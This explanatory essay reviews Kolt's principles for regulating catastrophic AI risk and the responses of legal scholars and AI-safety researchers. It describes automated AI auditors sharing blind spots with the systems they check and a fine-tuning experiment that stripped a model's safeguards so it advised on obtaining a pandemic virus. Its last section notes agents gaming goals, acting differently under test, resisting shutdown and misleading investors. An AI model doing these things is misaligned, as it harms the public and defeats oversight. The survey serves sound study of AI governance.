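Kolt calls regulation scalable if it keeps working as AI systems become more numerous and more complex. He thinks rules requiring human oversight do not scale. If a system makes a million decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 10,000 full-time staff. The expense could also price out the people who would gain most from a cheap AI service because they cannot afford a lawyer or other professional.

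Kolt somewhat overstates what European law demands. The passage he quotes from the draft AI Act requires that people be *able* to oversee a high-risk system effectively, not that they check every decision. Checking a sample would take far less work, but it could easily miss rare faults. If ten of the million daily decisions were dangerous, staff who checked a random 1% would find one about every ten days.

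Kolt proposes automating much of the auditing. He would rather pay engineers to build auditing tools than hire large numbers of officials, and he cites research that uses one language model to search for faults in another. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a private regulator that collects data from self-driving cars and uses machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely. Kolt quotes Hadfield's prediction that regulating AI will take almost as much AI as the regulated systems, or more. OpenAI gave a lower estimate, a fifth, for its own new monitoring.

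An automated auditor may, however, share faults with the system it checks, especially if both are built on the same model or trained on similar data. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of dangerous outputs in ordinary tests, but half of the dangerous outputs in real use come from a blind spot that both systems share. At least half will then get through. This is the problem of the two safeguards again. Kolt cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", the risks of many people relying on the same algorithm, but he does not apply it to auditing.

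A regulator could reduce the danger by using an auditor from a different developer and having people check some of the cases the auditor passed. Human review would continue, but on a much smaller scale.

### Experimentation

Kolt doubts that lawmakers have already found the best ways to regulate AI. He points out that the main American and European proposals all relied on transparency, which might turn out to be technically impossible or of little use. For example, an explanation of how a system writes computer code at high speed may do little to make the code safer. He wants governments to try several methods, measure the results and drop the methods that fail.

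Kolt's example is a bounty scheme that pays people who find flaws in high-risk AI systems. The government would first compare the flaws bounty hunters find with those that companies already report. It would then divide the bounty hunters into groups at random and offer each group a different reward. Because the groups would otherwise be similar, any large difference in their results would probably come from the rewards. Finally, officials would secretly plant flaws in several systems and see whether anyone found them.

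Nobody knows how many flaws a system contains, so officials can't tell from the number of reports how many remain. Planting known flaws lets them measure what share of that set the hunters catch. If officials plant 20 flaws, for example, the hunters might find 18, or 90%. But the figure covers only flaws that officials could imagine, and a black swan is likely to come from something else. A criminal might also find a planted flaw first, so officials would be wise to plant them in copies of critical systems.

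The legal scholar Matthew Wansley supports regulatory experiments, and has proposed temporarily banning risky new technologies while regulators run such experiments. But in a passage Kolt quotes, Wansley warns that randomised experiments on catastrophic risks "might not be feasible or ethical". A government could not, for example, give half the country's power stations weaker protection to see whether more of them failed. Some harms also take decades to appear, which is too long for a temporary ban.

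The bounty scheme mostly escapes this objection because it randomises rewards and leaves everyone's protection the same. A government could use it to learn which reward brings in more reports of flaws, but not whether those reports make a catastrophe less likely, which is the question Kolt's article is about.

### Weighing the worst case

All of this costs money and may slow useful inventions, so governments need a way to decide how much caution is justified. American agencies normally use cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a rule's expected gains against its expected costs. That is hard when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from measurable risks, such as the odds of a lottery.

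One of the two alternatives Kolt considers is the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", which supports strict limits on a technology that might be dangerous. He rejects it because it gives too little weight to the benefits people lose without the technology, and because regulation can itself do harm. Some lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made it harder for people to get medical care.

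The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Kolt, Sunstein considers it a poor guide to most public policy but important in some cases of Knightian uncertainty, which can arise with pandemics, climate change and new technologies.

An invented case shows how the methods differ. A government must choose between light and strict rules for AI. The numbers represent the total benefit or loss to society.

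| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Average if the chance is 1% | Average if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | +100 | −1,000 | +89 | +45 |
| Strict rules | +60 | −100 | +58.4 | +52 |

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, light rules give an average of 100 − 1,100*p* and strict rules give 60 − 160*p*. Strict rules therefore do better on average only when *p* is above about 4.3%. Maximin always selects strict rules, because their worst outcome is a loss of 100, compared with 1,000 under light rules. It would select them even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, when they would almost certainly leave society 40 worse off, and this is a good reason to limit the use of maximin.

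Kolt's fifth principle is a compromise. He wants cost-benefit analysis to put "greater weight on worst-case outcomes", but he never says how much. If the government counts catastrophic losses three times over, the analysis favours strict rules whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.5%. Counting them ten times over lowers the threshold to 0.4%. If experts agree the chance is between 2% and 4%, ordinary analysis favours light rules across that whole range while triple weighting favours strict ones, so the decision depends entirely on the weight.

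A government that applies extra weight also still needs probabilities. If it doesn't know whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 10%, it can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. Maximin avoids this problem, but only by ignoring probability.

Strict rules might also lead to catastrophe. Suppose they delay an AI tool that would have stopped a pandemic, resulting in a loss of 1,200. Strict rules would then have the worse worst case, so maximin would select light rules, however unlikely the pandemic is. Kolt accepts the general point and writes that neither action nor inaction is "safe by default". He adds that heavy restrictions could hold back work on making AI safer. The extra weight he gives to disasters would therefore have to apply to those that regulation causes as well as those it prevents.

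Circular A-4, the federal guidance on these questions, has changed twice since 2023. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the president. The 2003 version says that when uncertainty is too great, an agency may describe separate scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. An agency could then show officials the first two columns of the table above, but it would still need another way to choose between the rows.

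Kolt notes that an April 2023 draft of Circular A-4 included catastrophic risks in the cost-benefit framework. OMB issued the final version that November to replace the 2003 circular. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Trump administration withdrew it in early 2025 and restored the 2003 text. In January 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. That makes any new rule harder to issue, including one meant to prevent a disaster.

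Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards for the most powerful models would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the invented case, light rules would pass this test until the chance of catastrophe reached about 9%, because the average result is positive up to that point. But strict rules give a better average result once the chance reaches 4.3%. Under the bill's definition, safeguards are acceptable if the model does more good than harm, even if stricter safeguards would do better. Read literally, the definition requires less caution than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and much less than Kolt recommends.

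## How legal scholars and AI-safety researchers responded

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the same year as Kolt's article, the American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin call his article one of "two notable exceptions" in a legal literature with little on whether to regulate AI as a technology. They mostly cite Kolt in support and thank him in their acknowledgements, and he has since cited them, so their agreement is a weak test of his argument. The stronger objections come from writers whose criticism extends beyond his article.

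### Regulating AI before anyone uses it

Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants asked a language model built by Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus and said they wanted to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice.

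Laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, do little about a system like this. Arbel and colleagues therefore want "systemic" regulation, by which they mean rules for AI as a technology, from design and training through to sale. Kolt and the EU use the word differently. Arbel and colleagues argue that some dangers come with the technology wherever it runs. For example, a program that can infer private facts from public data threatens everyone's privacy. They also argue that one law can leave fewer gaps than a separate law for each harm, and that developers cannot control what other people do with a general-purpose model once it spreads. A review of every new system might also catch dangers that no legislator thought of. This reason is close to Kolt's, but such a review has the same limit as hazard analysis, because examiners still need some idea of what to look for.

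Their principles overlap with Kolt's but are often stricter.

| | Kolt | Arbel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Act early, using tests, audits and whistleblowers | Require approval before development, possibly through licences |
| Safeguards | Combine several at different stages | The same, citing Kolt |
| Safety research | Use taxes or subsidies to raise spending | Give grants, and perhaps make developers pay for research |
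| Worst outcomes | Give them extra weight in cost-benefit analysis | Use maximin |

Arbel and colleagues describe an accident at OpenAI to show why approval should cover training. A coding error reversed the goal of a training run, so the model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst. The staff were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident, which fits Kolt's complaint that nobody kept a public record of laboratory failures.

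They describe their principles as "more concrete and pragmatic" than earlier work, citing Kolt's as an example. The claim is partly fair, since they name practices that governments might prohibit, including AI that improves itself or modifies its own source code. But such specific targets quickly become outdated. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a report by the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that Claude had written all of the creator's contributions to the product over thirty days. A broadly worded ban on self-modifying AI might now cover ordinary work at a leading company.

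Scholars disagree most about maximin. Arbel and colleagues apply it only to "plausible" worst cases, and argue that AI qualifies because hundreds of experts have warned of catastrophe. Under this limit, governments don't have to prepare for one-in-a-billion disasters. But the limit also makes maximin depend on probability, because someone must decide how likely a disaster has to be before it counts as plausible.

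Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that strict rules might block an AI tool that could stop a pandemic. They reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. But even if a government relaxed the rules in a day, a company might still need years to build the tool. Arbel and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote and answer that it cannot justify having no regulation at all. That is true, but it does not show that rules as strict as maximin recommends would do more good than harm.

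### What risk regulation leaves out

Kolt relies on Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), which also raises a concern that applies to his own proposal. Kaminski observes that American and European lawmakers have both turned to risk regulation, which tries to identify and reduce possible harms in advance. They had other tools, from outright bans to class-action lawsuits, and Kaminski argues that choosing risk regulation brings "policy baggage".

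Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its problems so that they can, so officials may never ask whether anyone should use it at all. It works best on harms that officials can measure and tends to overlook people who are already marginalised. It can also make political choices look technical, and it rarely compensates people who are harmed.

The point about measurement is awkward for Kolt because he wants regulators to protect elections and public debate, but also to use cost-benefit analysis. An analyst can put a price on a wrecked power station much more easily than on lost trust in the courts. Unless officials correct for this, Kolt's preferred method could give the least weight to the institutional damage he accuses others of neglecting. The extra weight he gives to the worst outcomes is also a political choice, since it depends on how much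 the public is willing to give up for more caution.

Kaminski adds that the lighter kinds of risk regulation lack the feedback that lawsuits provide. This matters less for the catastrophes Kolt discusses, because courts learn from repeated cases and a catastrophe may happen only once.

Risk regulation also comes in several forms, and Kaminski identifies at least four:

- numerical risk assessment, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s;
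- democratic oversight, as under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of their plans;
- a British approach that directs regulators' effort towards the greatest risks;
- risk management inside organisations, as in the NIST framework.

Kolt's cost-benefit principle belongs to the numerical tradition, but democratic oversight might suit his concern for institutions better, because citizens can object to a change in public life even if nobody has put a price on it.

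### Imagining disasters in advance

Cost-benefit analysis and maximin both require someone to list what could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that nobody can complete that list for advanced AI. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like. With AI, there are possible disasters that nobody has thought of. The problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which only the probabilities are unknown.

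Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They want to shrink the third group by imagining events before they happen. They take as their model an exercise in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Although no such attack has happened, insurers can use these details to work out what property they cover downwind.

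For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. The agency could be a public body, a charity or an insurer.
2. Experienced underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates of those too.
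4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story and begins again.

A useful story includes a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. For example, if a terrorist in the story asks an AI model for a recipe and then needs a laboratory, a government might have certain requests trigger checks on laboratories.

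If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who relies on history and does no organised speculation notices only a fraction π of this risk, and so underestimates it by (1 − π)λξ. For example, an event that would cost $400 billion and happens once in 200 years on average has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the analyst notices a tenth of that risk, the estimate is $200 million, which is $1.8 billion too low.

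This result holds only if the underwriters are right on average, and nobody can check their estimates against disasters that have not happened. Vivid stories may also frighten people into exaggerating the danger. Carpenter and colleagues would therefore keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who could read each story sceptically and give it a low probability. If the underwriters were frightened too, the process could lead a government to ban or delay AI without good reason, especially in the early rounds.

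Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although one newly discovered flaw could lead to a series of attacks. Publishing stories may teach criminals, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions its overseers had not imagined. Some stories should therefore stay secret, which conflicts with the fifth step. Some disasters will also remain unknown, however many stories the agency collects.

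They mention Kolt only in passing, citing him alongside Taleb for the principle that regulators and developers should concentrate on surprising, extreme events. Their method deliberately ignores slow changes in risk, so it suits Kolt's example of an attack on aviation but not the gradual erosion of institutions. It would still help with his fifth principle by giving officials rough probabilities, but they could not use it to decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes, because the model assumes a risk-neutral policymaker.

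A 2025 position paper, *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, proposes that AI systems should become better at handling rare events as they encounter new ones. "Antifragile" is Taleb's term for things that gain from disorder. The paper criticises fixed tests because conditions keep changing, and its approach does not require a complete list of disasters in advance. But a system can learn this way only from failures that people survive and can repair, so the approach suits frequent small shocks better than a single irreversible one.

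### The case for restraint

Other writers doubt that governments should regulate so far ahead of events. Dickinson, who opposes attempts to "future-proof" the law, would mainly have judges apply general legal principles to new technologies case by case. In this view, technology forecasts are unreliable, and laws that legislators pass in alarm can protect established companies from competitors.

Kolt also doubts forecasts but draws the opposite conclusion. Judges usually act after harm has occurred, and the company responsible may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues add that courts are likely to be overworked and that victims will often struggle to trace AI harms to a particular wrongdoer. They still want lawsuits alongside regulation, because a trial can expose misconduct inside a company. These limits on lawsuits make Dickinson's case strongest where harms are modest,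 repeated and easy to trace.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a technology people can control by fairly ordinary means. Kolt cites it among works that question whether AI with general human-level ability is feasible.

Their preference does not depend on that question, because fixing the weaknesses in a water company's control system helps whether an attacker uses a powerful AI model, a weak one or none. Resilience also protects against models that people have already copied, which a licensing law cannot recall. Kolt could accept much of this as part of his second principle, which combines safeguards of different kinds. But no society can recover from every disaster, and resilience leaves his problem of externalities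 unsolved, because the water company would pay for protection against a danger that an AI developer helped to create.

### Present harms and future ones

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. The journal Nature made this case in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Kolt thinks regulators should attend to both kinds of harm.

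Arbel and colleagues defend that position at length and call the dispute a "false choice". They argue that once a government has rules for today's systems, legislators can amend them as new dangers appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it does widespread damage. Concern about catastrophe may also win support for regulation from people who don't normally worry about privacy or discrimination. For comparison, they cite research in which experiencing the immediate effects of climate change altered people's opinions about the problem as a whole.

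This is mainly an argument about politics, and a comparison with climate change is weak evidence for it. The EU has since put both kinds of protection in one law, so lawmakers can pursue them together. But in 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring while keeping the timetable for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and leaves discrimination to other laws. Neither case proves that one concern displaced the other, since businesses had their own reasons to seek delays, but they show that rules against catastrophe can advance while protections for individuals are delayed.

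### Kolt's later work

Kolt has continued to revise his argument. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) use the study of complex systems to explain why prediction is difficult. The many parts of such systems affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, and the internet outage can then cause more power cuts. A flaw in one AI model may similarly spread through the products and infrastructure that depend on it.

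The paper keeps three ideas from the 2024 article: act early, use methods that work at large scale, and revise rules as information arrives. It also keeps the comparison between new AI abilities and freezing water, but leaves out the regulatory market and the bounty experiment. Kolt and colleagues are warier of automated auditing, warning that using AI models to evaluate other models could create dangerous feedback loops, though they still think it may become necessary.

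Kolt and colleagues also find a new fault in the final EU AI Act, whose definition of "systemic risk" covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". They object that this largely ignores the unpredictable way harm spreads between connected systems.

The biggest change concerns precaution. Kolt rejected the precautionary principle in 2024, partly because some pandemic lockdowns had done harm. The 2025 paper uses early lockdowns as an example of justified action on incomplete evidence. Its reasoning is that when harm spreads quickly, delay multiplies the damage, while the downsides of early action often only add up.

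Suppose an AI fault might cause $1 million of damage in its first week, with the weekly damage doubling every week after that. After ten weeks the total would be about $1 billion. Restrictions that prevent the damage for $2 million a week would cost $20 million over the same period, so they are worth imposing at once if there is more than about a 2% chance that the fault is real. If the damage stayed at $1 million a week, the restrictions would cost more than they saved even if the fault were certain.

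This gives officials a better reason for caution than the unspecified extra weight proposed in 2024, because it ties the case for acting early to how fast a harm would spread. But regulators must judge that speed before the evidence is available. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and leave the details to future research.

*Superintelligence and Law* moves further from the original article, to AI agents that could outperform people at most mental work. Kolt asks how to design them to follow legal rules and principles, an aim he calls "legal alignment". For example, an agent researching a market for a new company might break a website's terms of use or give investors false forecasts. Punishment may not deter such an agent, and people may be unable to switch off one that is more capable than they are. Kolt would prefer agents that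 treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, but he considers it an open question whether researchers can build them. Agents already find shortcuts around their goals, and often behave differently when they recognise a test.

Kolt cites *Algorithmic Black Swans* here only for the modest point that it is prudent to consider the consequences of a development that may never happen. He leaves out the five principles but returns to the worry about shared faults. A legislature and a court might both use agents built on the same model, and so bring the same errors into statutes and judgments.

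Legal alignment would not remove the need for the laws that Kolt wanted in 2024, because an agent that follows the law can still cause harm that the law overlooks. Legislators wrote existing law for people and human organisations, and Kolt warns that billions of agents could obey it while their combined decisions did serious damage. He addressed his five principles to human lawmakers, but he now expects that AI systems may eventually help write the laws that govern them. Anthropic already credits several Claude models with helping to draft the document that guides Claude's behaviour.
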